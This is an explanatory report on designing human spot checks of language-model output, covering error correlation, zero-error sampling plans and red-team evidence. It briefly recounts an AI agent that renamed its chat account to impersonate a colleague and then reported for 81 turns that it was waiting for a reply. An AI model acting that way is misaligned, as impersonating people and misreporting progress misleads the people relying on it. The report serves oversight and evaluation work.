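# Designing human spot checks of AI output when errors are rare, correlated and silent

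## What makes AI errors hard to spot-check?

In a spot check, someone inspects a small share of a large number of items to learn about the rest. Factories and auditors have long used spot checks. Organisations now use them on the output of AI systems, mainly large language models, which are programs that learn from a very large body of text and generate new text on request. These models draft letters, summarise case files, sort complaints or write code much faster than people can read the results, so a person may see only one output in a hundred.

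One flawed instruction to an AI can spoil hundreds of letters, and a wrong sentence can read as fluently as a correct one. The usual calculations for spot checks assume that errors occur independently and that inspectors recognise a defect when they look at it. Both assumptions are therefore doubtful for AI output.

The running example in this report is an organisation that sends customers 100,000 AI-written letters a week, 100 from each of 1,000 templates. Reviewers read 1,000 of these letters each week, chosen at random. In a typical week 100 letters are wrong, though nobody in the organisation knows that number.

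### Four purposes of a spot check

An error-rate estimate gives the share of outputs that are wrong, with a margin of uncertainty. In the example, a random sample of 1,000 letters contains one wrong letter on average, but by chance it can contain none or three, so one week's estimate can range from 0 to 0.3 percent.

Detecting a fault means finding out whether something broke, when, and in which part of the stream. Checking last month's letters makes the estimate of the long-run error rate more precise, but it does little to reveal what broke on Tuesday.

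Deciding whether to release a batch requires a rule set in advance, such as releasing the batch if reviewers find at most one error in 200 letters. The review also has to finish before the letters are sent.

Random review is a poor way to find and repair individual wrong letters. A reviewer who reads one letter in a hundred will see about one of the 100 wrong letters each week, and the other 99 will go out.

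Correcting letters and estimating the overall error rate require different samples. A reviewer who wants to correct letters should start with those that drew a complaint or on which the system reported low confidence. That sample can't be used to estimate the overall error rate. The estimate requires randomly chosen letters, most of which will be correct.

Even when the sample is random, the right calculation depends on what the estimate is for. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, asks whether the texts at hand are the whole population of interest or a sample from a larger one. In a decision about whether to release this week's batch, the batch is the whole population, so the quirks of its 1,000 templates are fixed features of what is being measured. If the estimate should still hold next month, the templates are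 themselves a sample, and next month's may behave differently.

### Rare, silent and correlated

The error rate, p, is the share of outputs that are wrong, which in the example is 100 out of 100,000, or 0.1 percent. The review rate, f, is the share of outputs that a person checks, here 1 percent. Errors are rare, for practical purposes, when p is so low that a normal sample contains only a handful of wrong outputs or none.

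Rarity also makes the textbook formulas less reliable. Anglin simulated the Wald interval, the margin of error that most introductory statistics courses teach, for proportions up to 0.95. The interval should contain the true value in 95 percent of samples. With high proportions and fewer than 50 texts, it often did so in less than 90 percent of samples, and in some settings in 60 percent or less. A process that is right 99.9 percent of the time has a proportion much closer to 1 than any in that simulation.

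The catch rate, s, is the probability that a reviewer who is shown a wrong output recognises it as wrong. If a reviewer sees ten wrong letters and flags seven, s is 0.7. Reviewers find a wrong letter only if they draw it and then recognise it as wrong, so its chance of discovery is f × s, or 0.7 percent. The expected number of errors found each week falls from one to 0.7.

Ordinary review records give little information about s. A catch rate has the same form as what Anglin and other statisticians call recall, the share of true cases that a classifier picks out. The sample size for estimating recall is the number of true cases, however many texts people read to find them. Anglin calculates that estimating a recall of 0.90 to within 0.05, at 90 percent confidence, takes 99 true cases. With p at 0.1 percent, reviewers would have to read about 99,000 letters to find 99 wrong ones. At 1,000 letters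 a week, that would take almost two years, and somebody else would still have to find the errors the reviewers missed.

A silent error causes no failed test, low-confidence score, alarm or complaint, so people can find it only by inspecting the output. A wrong appeal deadline in a well-formed letter is probably silent, at least until the deadline passes, unlike an error that stops a program from compiling.

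Some evidence on silent errors comes from AI agents, language models that carry out long tasks by choosing tools and acting on the results. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined the complete logs of 95 failed runs. In 72 percent of them, the log contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure, and in 88 percent of those cases no agent acted on it. A deviation was flagged in only 31 percent of runs, and no response removed the wrong state. A language model annotated the logs, with one instance per log. Because the sample includes only failed runs, the figures describe how failures unfold but not how often they occur.

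One of the logs that the paper discusses contains a good example of a silent error. An agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to somebody else. Nothing crashed, and for 81 turns the agent reported that it was waiting for a reply.

Errors are correlated when one wrong output makes it more likely that certain other outputs are wrong too. An output group is a set of outputs that share something that can make them fail together, such as a template, a source document or a model version. The within-group correlation, ρ, measures how much more alike two outputs from the same group are, in being right or wrong, than two outputs chosen at random. Medical statisticians use the same quantity for patients from one clinic or village, and *Analysing cluster randomised controlled trials using GLMM,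 GEE1, GEE2, and QIF* defines it as the correlation between the outcomes of any two members of a group, with zero meaning independence. When ρ = 1, the outputs in each group are all right or all wrong together.

For yes-or-no outcomes, if one output is wrong, the chance that another picked at random from its group is also wrong is p + ρ(1 − p). When p is tiny, this chance is very close to ρ.

The 100 weekly errors of the running example can be distributed in two ways. In case A, they are scattered randomly across the templates. A letter from the same template as a wrong letter then has about a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong, like any other letter, and ρ is about zero. In case B, two templates have 50 wrong letters each and the other 998 have none. For any wrong letter, 49 of the 99 others from its template are also wrong, which gives a ρ of 0.49. Both cases have the same error rate and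 the same average number of wrong letters in the sample. But finding a wrong letter in case A uncovers only that one, while in case B it can lead someone to 49 others from the same template.

### How one cause produces many errors

A language model's output depends on its weights (the numbers set during training), the instructions and template wrapped around the request, any documents the system fetched, the servers' settings and software, and the particular input. Only the particular input is specific to one output. An error in any of the other factors can affect every output that uses it, but which outputs fail depends on their inputs. For example, if a template contains a wrong sentence about refunds, letters that mention a refund will be wrong and the rest will be unaffected, so a shared error can cause half a group to fail.

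All of a model's outputs share the same weights, and a model tends to repeat its own mistakes. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (Kim, Berg-KirkPatrick and D'Antoni, 2026) collected invalid outputs from five fairly small open models on four tasks and used another model to write short filters, each matching a recurring mistake. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, kept calling an operation that does not exist in the programming language it was writing. Three filters matched 51.7 percent of that model's invalid programs on that task. On summaries that leaked private data, the three most productive filters matched between 32 and 76 percent of the leaks, depending on the model. Errors were not always this concentrated. For one model writing TypeScript, the top three filters matched none of the errors and the full set matched 4 percent. The programming mistakes are not silent, because a compiler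 reports them at once, but no compiler would catch a customer's name left in a summary.

A model can repeat the same wrong answer across cases that share a template or question format. In *DiagnosticIQ*, De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) built thousands of multiple-choice questions about repairing industrial equipment from 118 expert-written rules. They reversed the comparisons in the rules, turning "above" into "below", so that the original answer no longer followed. The best-scoring model on the benchmark still chose the original answer 63 percent of the time. Similarly, if an organisation changes one condition in a letter template, a model could keep giving the old answer in every letter based on it.

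A model may use a retrieved source correctly and still give a wrong answer because the source is bad. In *Who Gets Named*, Żatuchin (2026) asked four models with web search 120 questions, such as who is the best estate agent in a given city. Some searches returned pages about the wrong city, either Dublin, Ohio, or Warsaw, Indiana. The models seemed to name an individual in 29.3 percent of their answers about Irish estate agents, but the figure fell to 16.4 percent once Żatuchin removed the people and firms from same-named American cities. A reviewer who reads only the answer sees a plausible name and agency.

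A model update affects every later output, and a model that is better overall can be worse at one job. De Silva and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 64.8 percent on the maintenance questions, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released about a year earlier, scored 70.6 percent. The newer model had scored higher than the older one on a well-known test of general science. An organisation that changed models because of the science result would have introduced a cluster of new errors on the day it switched.

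Serving faults arise in the software between the model and the user. Żatuchin sent the first 600 requests for one of the four models to an address that did not support web search for that model. The model still returned answers, written from memory, and Żatuchin had to collect all 600 again. Wang and colleagues scanned one public collection of agent logs and found that in 26 of 58 runs of one system, the model provider's content filter had crashed the coordinating agent. The surrounding software then put out a final answer that no agent had produced.

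From here on, "fault" means a shared cause that starts at some moment and makes outputs wrong until somebody finds and removes it. Template errors, bad sources, updates and serving problems are usually faults. A habit in the weights is present throughout a model version, so comparing this week's outputs with last week's will not expose it.

### Three faults in one product

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and two related products complained that answers had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three separate changes.

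On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort (how much the model thinks before answering) because long waits made the program look frozen. In the company's own tests, lower effort had slightly reduced quality and greatly shortened delays. Anthropic reversed the change on April 7.

On March 26 it shipped an efficiency change that was meant to delete the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the software delete the reasoning again at every later turn of that session. The model kept working with less and less record of why it had acted as it did, and users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. A fix came on April 10.

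On April 16, Anthropic released a new model and added an instruction that capped the length of replies. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, the company ran a broader set of tests and found that the instruction lowered the score on one of them by 3 percent. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

Routine checking may reveal little, as the session bug shows. The change that introduced it passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and trial use by staff. The bug affected only sessions that had once been idle for an hour, and two unrelated internal experiments made it hard to reproduce. Finding the root cause took more than a week.

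Each of the three changes affected a different slice of traffic on a different schedule. Together, they looked like a broad, patchy decline, which Anthropic at first found hard to tell from normal variation in user feedback. In the running example's terms, case B looked like case A. The errors had a specific common cause, "sessions that have been idle for an hour", but nobody was sorting complaints by that property.

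The errors were not silent by the strict definition, since users noticed and complained, and Anthropic says those complaints led it to the problems. But programmers who watch an agent work for hours are unusually good at noticing errors. Someone who receives a single letter has nothing to compare it with, and nobody reads a summary that goes straight into a database.

### How strong the correlation is

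Few measurements of ρ for AI output exist, and the ones below come from test sets and experiments. Published figures from deployed systems are scarce. The studies also define groups differently and record different outcomes, so a value of ρ means little unless the group and outcome are specified.

The closest measurement of how right and wrong outputs cluster comes from Zhang and Martinez (2026), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*. They asked seven open models to judge ten times whether each answer to a reasoning question was correct, and treated one model's ten verdicts on an item as a group. On the balanced part of the test set, ρ lay between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten verdicts carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Asking the same model again therefore mostly produces the same mistake. These verdicts are about as closely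 related as outputs can be. Letters to different customers from one template share much less than ten answers to the same question, so the range is better read as a ceiling for template groups than as a typical value.

De Silva and colleagues used groups that look more like templates. Each group had about 44 question variants built from one maintenance rule, and each answer was scored right or wrong. They report a mean ρ of 0.896 over 30 models and a design effect of about 40. The design effect is the factor by which grouping inflates the variance of an estimate, so 5,180 questions are worth about 130 independent ones.

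The published value of ρ, the correlation between two single answers on the same rule, is 0.896, which does not fit the rest of the paper's data. If ρ were near 0.9, a model would get almost every rule either entirely right or entirely wrong, yet only 7.3 percent of the combinations of rule and model have scores of exactly 0 or 100 percent. The confidence intervals computed by rule are 3.2 times as wide as the naive ones. Squaring 3.2 gives a design effect of about 10, which for 44 questions per rule corresponds to a ρ of roughly 0.2. The spread of scores between rules points to a similar value. The published number looks like the reliability of a rule's average score over all its questions, which is always higher than the correlation between two single answers. For planning based on this benchmark, 0.2 is the safer value.

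Żatuchin measured an intraclass correlation (ρ) of 0.258 among 20 answers to the same prompt, five from each of four models, with a design effect of 5.9. The outcome was whether the answer named a person, so the study did not measure errors. Clustering varied widely between markets, even though the same models answered the same kind of question on the same day. The design effect was 2.31 for Polish prompts and 8.86 for Baltic ones. With 20 answers per prompt, these correspond to ρ of about 0.07 and 0.41, a sixfold difference.

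| Study | What a group was | Outcome | ρ | Design effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Martinez | Ten verdicts by one model on one item | Right or wrong | 0.50 to 0.93 | 5.5 to 9.3 |
| De Silva and colleagues | About 44 questions from one rule | Right or wrong | 0.90 as published, about 0.2 recalculated | About 40 as published, about 10 recalculated |
| Żatuchin | 20 answers to one prompt, from four models | Person named or not | 0.26 | 5.9 |

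None of these values transfers directly to a stream of outputs in which one in a thousand is wrong. For a yes-or-no outcome, ρ depends on how common the outcome is, as *How should a cluster randomized trial be analyzed?* points out, and errors were far more common on these tests. When errors are rare, it helps to estimate ρ from the faults that cause them. Suppose that a fault causes errors in a share h of each group it affects, and that a share c of all errors comes from such faults while the rest are scattered. Then ρ is about c × h. In case B, every error comes from a fault and each fault causes errors in half its group, so ρ is about 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. If half of the 100 errors were scattered instead, ρ would be about 0.25.

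### Estimating ρ from review records

An organisation can estimate its own ρ if it records the verdict on every checked output and the groups the output belonged to. A letter can be grouped by its template, the documents the system fetched for it, the model version, the instruction version, the server and the hour. Each grouping has its own ρ, and a grouping with a clearly higher value than the others suggests where the shared cause lies. The Anthropic case is a reason to record more groupings than seem necessary.

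The standard estimator comes from the analysis of variance, which compares the variation between groups with the variation inside them. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in primary care patients with type 2 diabetes* applies it to yes-or-no outcomes such as whether a patient received a foot examination. For m checks per group,

ρ = (MSB − MSW) / (MSB + (m − 1) × MSW).

MSB measures the variation between groups. It is m times the sum of the squared differences between each group's share of wrong outputs and the overall share, divided by the number of groups minus one. MSW measures the variation within groups. It is m times the sum of each group's share of wrong outputs multiplied by its share of right ones, divided by the number of checks minus the number of groups.

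Suppose reviewers check ten letters from each of 100 templates and find ten errors, five in one template and one in each of five others. The mean square between templates (MSB) is 0.0293 and the mean square within templates (MSW) is 0.0078, so the intraclass correlation ρ is 0.22. Counting by hand gives nearly the same answer. Pairing each of the ten wrong letters with the nine other checked letters from its template makes 90 pairs. In 20 of those pairs, or 22 percent, the other letter is also wrong, while 1 percent of all the checked letters are wrong.

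The estimate of ρ depends on a single group out of 100. Without the one bad template, it drops to about zero. *How should a cluster randomized trial be analyzed?* notes that estimates of ρ are often very imprecise, especially with few groups. Rare errors make them even less precise because most groups contribute only zeros. It is better to use records from several months than from one week, and to report an interval rather than a single number.

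Missed errors bias the estimated error correlation, ρ, downwards. If reviewers catch each wrong letter independently with probability s, the estimate is roughly s times the true value, so a true ρ of 0.5 appears as 0.35 when s is 0.7. The bias is greater if all reviewers overlook the same kind of mistake, because a group full of errors is then recorded as error-free.

In the running example, the weekly sample is too small to show the clustering. A thousand random reviews across 1,000 templates average one per template. Even if reviewers caught every error in the sample, they would find two wrong letters from the same template in only about 17 percent of weeks in case B. In the other weeks, the records would look just as they do in case A.

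Reviewers can estimate ρ with less reading by following up on the errors they find in the random sample. Each time they find one, they read ten more letters chosen at random from the same template. Each of these letters has a p + ρ(1 − p) chance of being wrong. Because p is small, the share of wrong letters among the ten is nearly a direct estimate of ρ. It would average about five out of ten in case B and almost always be zero in case A. These extra readings need their own column in the records, because mixing them into the random sample would inflate the estimated error rate.

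## How much does a clean sample prove?

A clean sample is one in which the reviewers found no error. If the reviewers in the running example recognise 70 percent of the wrong letters they read, about half of their weekly samples will be clean, even though 100 letters are wrong every week. A clean sample proves more the less often it would turn up if the error rate were too high.

### Acceptance plans

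Factories use acceptance sampling to decide whether to take delivery of a batch. An inspector draws n items at random and accepts the batch if at most c of them (the acceptance number) are defective. The operating characteristic curve plots the chance of acceptance against the true defect rate. The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* describes a batch of 1,000 parts with n = 134 and c = 3. The inspector accepts the batch about 97 percent of the time if 1 percent of the parts are defective, and about 8 percent of the time if 5 percent are.

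Every plan can reject a good batch or accept a bad one. Truong, Miranda and Kissling (2026), in *AccSamplingDesign*, call the chances of these errors the producer's risk and the consumer's risk. Planners conventionally allow 5 percent for the producer's risk and 10 percent for the consumer's.

The table shows the chance of acceptance under four plans for the letters, if errors are independent and reviewers catch all of them.

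| Share of letters wrong | At most 1 error in 200 | No error in 200 | No error in 1,000 | No error in 2,995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | over 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 74% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 82% | 37% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 74% | 37% | 0.7% | under 0.1% |
| 1% | 40% | 13% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

A rule that allows one error in a sample of 200 letters would release a batch with 1,000 wrong letters 40 percent of the time. Reviewers have to read thousands of letters to tell apart error rates around one in a thousand.

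The last three plans accept only samples with no errors. *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2016), the International Plant Protection Convention's standard for checking shipments for pests, notes that many national agencies apply the same rule to quarantine pests. It also warns that this rule does not amount to zero tolerance, since pests may remain in the uninspected part of a shipment.

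Zero-error plans need the fewest checks for a given consumer's risk, but they reject many good batches. With 2,995 checks, reviewers would hold back about a quarter of the batches that contain only ten wrong letters in 100,000. *KinyaMed* (2026), a paper on test data for an AI system, shows how many more checks it can take to avoid this. Zero errors in 368 independent test items rule out an error rate of 1 percent at two-sided 95 percent confidence, but a system with a true rate of 0.5 percent would pass that test only 16 percent of the time. Giving that system an 80 percent chance of passing takes 2,470 items and a rule that allows some errors.

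### The arithmetic of zero errors

If errors are independent, a random letter is correct with probability 1 − p, and n random letters are all correct with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

For p = 0.1 percent, the result is 2,994.2, so reviewers need 2,995 clean letters, or three weeks' work in the example. Since ln(0.05) is very close to −3 and, when p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, n is about 3/p. Likewise, after n clean checks, the 95 percent upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) credits this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. One clean week of 1,000 letters gives an upper limit of 0.3 percent, so a batch of 100,000 could still contain up to 300 wrong letters.

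The 95 percent is the share of batches the procedure would catch if each had 0.1 percent of its letters wrong. The other 5 percent would pass. The probability that a batch that passed is bad depends on how common bad batches are, which the sample alone can't establish.

When errors are rare and checks are few, finding zero errors is often the most likely result even if the process is faulty. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes an AI experiment in which tools were meant to fail at random, some of them very rarely. At the three lowest failure rates, none of the 90 experimental cells recorded a failure. There were too few trials to expect one, so the results at those rates do not show how the model behaves when a tool fails.

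If reviewers miss some errors, more checks are needed. Replacing p in the formula with p × s, where s is the share of errors that reviewers catch, gives 4,992 checks at a catch rate of 60 percent. This assumes that reviewers are equally likely to notice the error in each wrong letter. If they never notice a certain kind of error, no number of clean checks can rule it out.

The strength of the evidence from a clean sample depends on the number of checks, and hardly at all on the review rate f. According to IPPC's tables, inspectors who want a 95 percent chance of detecting a 0.1 percent infestation must inspect 2,588 units from a shipment of 10,000, 2,950 from 100,000 and 2,972 from 200,000. An organisation that always checks 1 percent of its letters would read 100 from a batch of 10,000 and 2,000 from a batch of 200,000, so it would be much less likely to detect the same error rate in the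 smaller batch.

The formula also assumes that reviewers fix the number of checks in advance. Suppose they instead restart the count after every error and declare the process sound once they reach 2,995 clean letters in a row. Even if the error rate stayed at 0.1 percent, they would reach that run after about 19,000 letters on average. IPPC forbids repeating a sample to get a different result, unless there is a technical reason such as a sampling mistake.

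Some organisations need to look at results continually and stop when they have seen enough. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, developed an upper limit on the probability that the next output contains a kind of failure testers haven't seen before. The limit stays valid however often testers look at it. On records of real coding-agent sessions, it was tighter than a standard estimate corrected for repeated looks. The basic version assumes independent inputs, so it doesn't remove the problem of grouped errors.

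### This week's batch or the process behind it

Grouping affects a claim about this week's 100,000 letters differently from a claim about the process that wrote them.

The number of wrong letters in this week's batch is fixed, and only the selection of letters for review is random. In a simple random draw, every set of 1,000 letters is equally likely, so the chance that the sample misses all 100 wrong letters is 37 percent whether the errors are scattered (case A) or sit in two templates (case B). The number of wrong letters in the sample follows the hypergeometric distribution, which depends only on the batch size, the sample size and the number of wrong letters in the batch.

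The plant health standard seems to contradict this, warning that clustering always lowers the chance of finding an infestation. A comment on the draft, published by IPPC, objected that the required sample size is the same for any arrangement of pests if inspectors draw the units at random. The objection is correct for a simple random draw, but the warning applies when inspectors open a few boxes and examine everything inside, as the standard's own calculation for clustered pests assumes. If reviewers read all 100 letters from each of ten random templates, they would still read 1,000 letters, but in case B they would miss both bad templates 98 percent of the time.

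Suppose reviewers want to judge a process's long-run error rate from one week's letters. Nine weeks out of ten are free of errors, and in the tenth a fault spoils 1 percent of the letters, so the long-run rate is 0.1 percent. A random sample of 3,000 letters from one week will be clean about 90 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent if the errors were spread evenly over the weeks. A clean sample is good evidence that this week was free of the fault, but almost no evidence about the long-run rate, because the reviewers have observed only one week. The within-group correlation ρ between letters of the same week is only 0.009 here, so even a very small correlation can matter when all the checks come from one group.

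### The design effect

The usual correction for grouping starts from the variance of the number of errors found. Take m checks from one group. Each check has a variance of p(1 − p). There are m(m − 1) ordered pairs of different checks, and each pair adds a covariance of ρp(1 − p). The total variance is

m × p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Without correlation, the variance of the number of errors in a group of m checks would be m × p(1 − p), where p is the error rate. A correlation of ρ between errors in the same group multiplies that variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, which is called the design effect. With 25 checks per group and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4. Dividing the number of checks by 3.4 gives the effective sample size, so 3,000 checks are as precise as about 880 independent ones. The same correction raises the number of checks required by the zero-error formula from 2,995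 to about 10,200.

*Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* (Stevenson, 2021) reports that ρ is typically between 0 and 0.05 for non-communicable animal diseases, and that values above 0.4 are uncommon. Most of the measurements for AI output in the previous section are above 0.05. With ρ = 0.2, the value recalculated for questions built from one maintenance rule, 25 checks per group would have a design effect of 5.8.

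More checks in the same group soon add little. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026), a study of repeated answers to the same question, shows that the effective sample size of one group cannot exceed 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.1, reading thousands of letters from one group is worth at most ten independent checks.

The correction also requires a clear unit of counting. Kaur discusses a safety test in Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported four flagged prompts out of 328. The model answered each prompt five times, giving 1,640 answers. The 95 percent interval for the share of prompts with a harmful answer is 0.33 to 3.09 percent. But users receive individual answers, and the share of harmful answers can't be calculated from the published count.

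For rare errors, the design effect is only an approximation, because the chance of a clean sample depends on the whole distribution of error rates across groups, not just their variance. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (Noonan, 2026) proved a related formula for estimated cutoffs but found no guarantee that it stays accurate as the proportion approaches 0 or 1. It also showed that a dataset's effective sample size depends on what is being estimated. The same 1,000 rows from a collection of documents gave about as much information as 217 independent rows for estimating a median, and about as much as 621 for a 95th percentile.

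### The beta-binomial model

The beta-binomial model calculates the chance of a clean sample directly. Each group first receives its own error rate, drawn from a beta distribution, and each output in the group is then wrong with that probability. Two parameters, α and β, set the shape of the beta distribution. They follow from p and ρ:

α = p(1 − ρ)/ρ and β = (1 − p)(1 − ρ)/ρ.

With p = 0.1 percent and ρ = 0.1, α is 0.009 and β is 8.991. After i clean checks in a group, the chance that the next output is wrong is α/(α + β + i), or 0.009/(9 + i). The chance that n checks are all clean is the product of the chances that each output is correct, given that the earlier ones were.

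Suppose a whole batch is one group because the same model version and server settings produced all of it. The first letter has a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong. After 91 clean letters, the chance that the next one is wrong falls to 0.009 percent, and after 2,999 it falls to 0.0003 percent. Multiplying the chances that each letter is correct gives a 95 percent chance that a sample of 3,000 is clean. If errors were independent, each letter would keep a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong, and the chance of a clean sample would be 5 percent.

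This happens because the model concentrates errors in a small share of batches. About 92 percent of batches have an error rate below one in 100,000, and the other 8 percent average about 1.3 percent. Most clean samples therefore come from batches that are almost free of errors, and reading more of such a batch reveals nothing about the next one. Doubling the sample to 6,000 letters lowers the chance of a clean result only from 94.9 to 94.3 percent. Bay and Yearick derive the general pattern for correct answers rather than errors. The chance of seeing none falls as a power of the sample size n, here n to the power −0.009, while under independence it falls exponentially.

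This result concerns the process rather than this particular batch. If reviewers drew the 3,000 clean letters at random and would have recognised an error, we can still be 95 percent confident that at most about 0.1 percent of the batch is wrong, however the errors are grouped.

The model also shows that the design effect can be far off. If the 3,000 checks are instead spread over 120 groups, with 25 checks in each, an effective sample size of 880 implies a 41 percent chance of a clean sample, but the beta-binomial model gives 23 percent. Reducing that chance to 5 percent takes about 6,100 checks under the model, compared with the 10,200 that the design effect suggests. Kaur calls substituting an effective sample size into the simple formula a heuristic, and recommends modeling the grouping instead.

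The beta distribution is an assumption, and a different pattern of errors with the same p and ρ can give a different answer. If 1 percent of groups have a fault that makes 10 percent of their outputs wrong, and all other groups are free of errors, p is still 0.1 percent and ρ is still about 0.1, but the chance that the same 3,000 checks are clean is 33 percent. An organisation that can describe the faults it fears is better off calculating with them directly.

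### Two-stage sampling for freedom from disease

Veterinary surveys do this when they look for a disease that may be absent. Infected animals cluster in herds or villages, so surveyors first draw villages and then animals within each village. The calculation needs three inputs, which carry over to AI output as follows:

- a, the share of groups that a fault affects;
- h, the share of outputs that are wrong within an affected group;
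- s, the catch rate.

The surveyors choose a and h in advance as the smallest problem they want to be able to detect. In Suresh, Ashwini and colleagues (2026), *A meta-analysis-guided sampling plan for estimating the prevalence*, these are the design prevalences for villages and animals. If reviewers read m outputs from an affected group, the chance that they find at least one error there is

H = 1 − (1 − h × s)^m.

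A randomly drawn group is affected with probability a, and reviewers then find an error in it with probability H. If they draw g groups, the chance of finding the fault somewhere is

1 − (1 − a × H)^g.

Suppose 1 percent of templates are affected (a) and 10 percent of the letters from an affected template contain errors (h). If reviewers catch every error, checking 25 letters from an affected template has a 93 percent chance of revealing the fault. Disease surveyors call this chance (H) the herd sensitivity, and they call the chance that the whole sample reveals at least one affected template the system sensitivity. For a system sensitivity of 95 percent, reviewers need to check 25 letters from each of 322 templates, or 8,050 letters. If they catch only 60 percent of errors, H falls to 79 percent and they need 380 templates, or 9,500 letters.

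When errors cluster in bad templates, a poor catch rate raises the number of checks needed by 18 percent, compared with two thirds when errors are independent. The increase is smaller because a reviewer who misses one wrong letter from a bad template usually has another chance to catch the problem. That advantage disappears if reviewers overlook the same mistake every time.

A claim about a fixed set of templates also requires a smaller sample. If exactly ten of 1,000 templates are affected, drawing about 330 is enough even at the 60 percent catch rate, because each draw without an error leaves fewer templates where the fault could be.

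Suresh and colleagues used the approach to plan 34,975 samples from 2,018 villages for 14 diseases in India. For brucellosis, a bacterial disease of livestock, they used a prevalence of 12 percent, pooled from 228 earlier studies, and planned 3,228 samples from 160 villages. A plan designed around 12 percent can't support a claim that a disease is as rare as one in a thousand, even if every sample is negative.

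Sample size matters less if almost all the samples come from the wrong groups. Between 2007 and 2010, 21 EU countries and Norway tested more than 13,000 deer and related animals for chronic wasting disease, a fatal brain disease, and found no cases. Ricci, Allende and colleagues (2017) report in *Chronic wasting disease (CWD) in cervids* that only 74 of the samples came from reindeer. In 2016, Norway confirmed the disease in a wild reindeer.

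By the rule of three, 13,000 clean samples from one well-mixed population would put the infection rate below about 0.02 percent. The 74 reindeer could only put the rate among reindeer below about 4 percent, assuming random selection and a perfect test. The disease may have arrived after the survey, so the later case does not prove that the survey missed it. In 2010 the European Food Safety Authority had concluded that there was no epidemic, but it left open the possibility of cases in unsampled areas. Ricci and colleagues proposed a two-stage design for the next round of surveillance, which draws farms or geographical areas at random and then tests high-risk animals within them.

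### Error rates too low for a clean sample

Kaur calculates how much a clean result should change someone's mind about the error rate. The calculation was written for red-teaming, in which testers send a model prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, but it applies to any spot check. It divides the chance of a clean sample under a higher error rate by the chance under a lower one. A ratio of 1 means the clean sample is no evidence either way, and a ratio near 0 means it strongly favours the lower rate.

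AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A clean result on all 520 is 0.77 times as likely if a model's harm rate is 0.1 percent as it is if the rate is 0.05 percent. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely would then give the higher one a probability of 44 percent. A model with a true rate of 0.1 percent would give no harmful answers on the test 59.4 percent of the time. The clean result does establish a 95 percent upper confidence limit on the harm rate of 0.57 percent, or about one in 174.

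For a fixed budget of N independent checks, there is an error rate below which a clean sample can't reach a chosen standard of evidence. If the lower rate is r times the higher one and the ratio has to fall to τ, this boundary is approximately

−ln(τ) / (N × (1 − r)).

With 100,000 checks, a lower rate that is half the higher one, and a ratio of 0.5, the boundary is about 0.0014 percent, or 1.4 errors in 100,000 outputs. Kaur argues that below this boundary, evaluators should look for other evidence instead of asking for larger passive tests.

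The boundary is much higher for an ordinary review team. At the running example's 1,000 letters a week, the same standard puts it at 0.14 percent. The actual error rate of 0.1 percent is below that, so one clean week cuts the odds that the rate is 0.1 percent rather than 0.05 percent by less than half. Pooling a year of weekly samples would lower the boundary to about 0.003 percent, but only if the process stayed the same all year and the checks were independent, because correlation between checks raises the boundary.

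How strict τ should be depends on how much worse it is to release a bad system than to delay a good one. If it is 100 times worse, and both error rates seem equally likely before the checks, the likelihood ratio has to fall to 0.01. Reaching that ratio takes 9,204 clean independent checks when comparing an error rate of 0.1 percent with 0.05 percent, and about half as many when comparing 0.1 percent with zero.

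A search that is likely to expose a problem if it exists can provide far more evidence than random prompts. In Kaur's illustration, an expert campaign provokes a harmful answer from a dangerous model 90 percent of the time and from an acceptable one 10 percent of the time. One campaign that finds nothing is then as much evidence as roughly 4,400 clean prompts from a passive test at a 0.1 percent harm rate. The evaluator has to know both percentages, because if the campaign succeeded equally often against both models, its failure would be no evidence. The 90 percent can be measured on a model known to have the problem, but few laboratories report such a measurement.

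## When does a sample say anything about the outputs nobody checked?

In the running example, reviewers read 1,000 letters a week and the other 99,000 go out unread. Suppose one week's sample contains five wrong letters instead of the usual one. Holding back the rest of the batch and reading more of it makes sense if something went wrong that week, but if the five errors were bad luck, the unread letters are no worse than usual.

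### Mood's theorem

In 1943 the statistician Alexander Mood proved that if each item in a batch is defective independently and with the same known probability, the number of defects in a random sample is independent of the number in the rest of the batch. With an error rate of 0.1 percent, the 99,000 unread letters contain 99 errors on average, whether the sample had none or five.

The result changes if the error rate p differs from batch to batch. Let μ be its average, r the number of errors among the n checked outputs, and u the number among the N − n unchecked ones. In a batch with error rate p, r averages np and u averages (N − n)p. Within that batch the two are independent, so their product averages n(N − n)p². Over all batches, the product averages n(N − n)E(p²), where E(p²) is the mean of p². The covariance, which is positive if r and u tend to be high together, is this figure minus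 the product of their separate averages, n(N − n)μ²:

Cov(r, u) = n(N − n)[E(p²) − μ²] = n(N − n)Var(p).

The variance of p is zero if every batch has the same error rate and positive otherwise. So in this model, a bad sample is a reason to suspect the rest of its batch only if error rates vary between batches.

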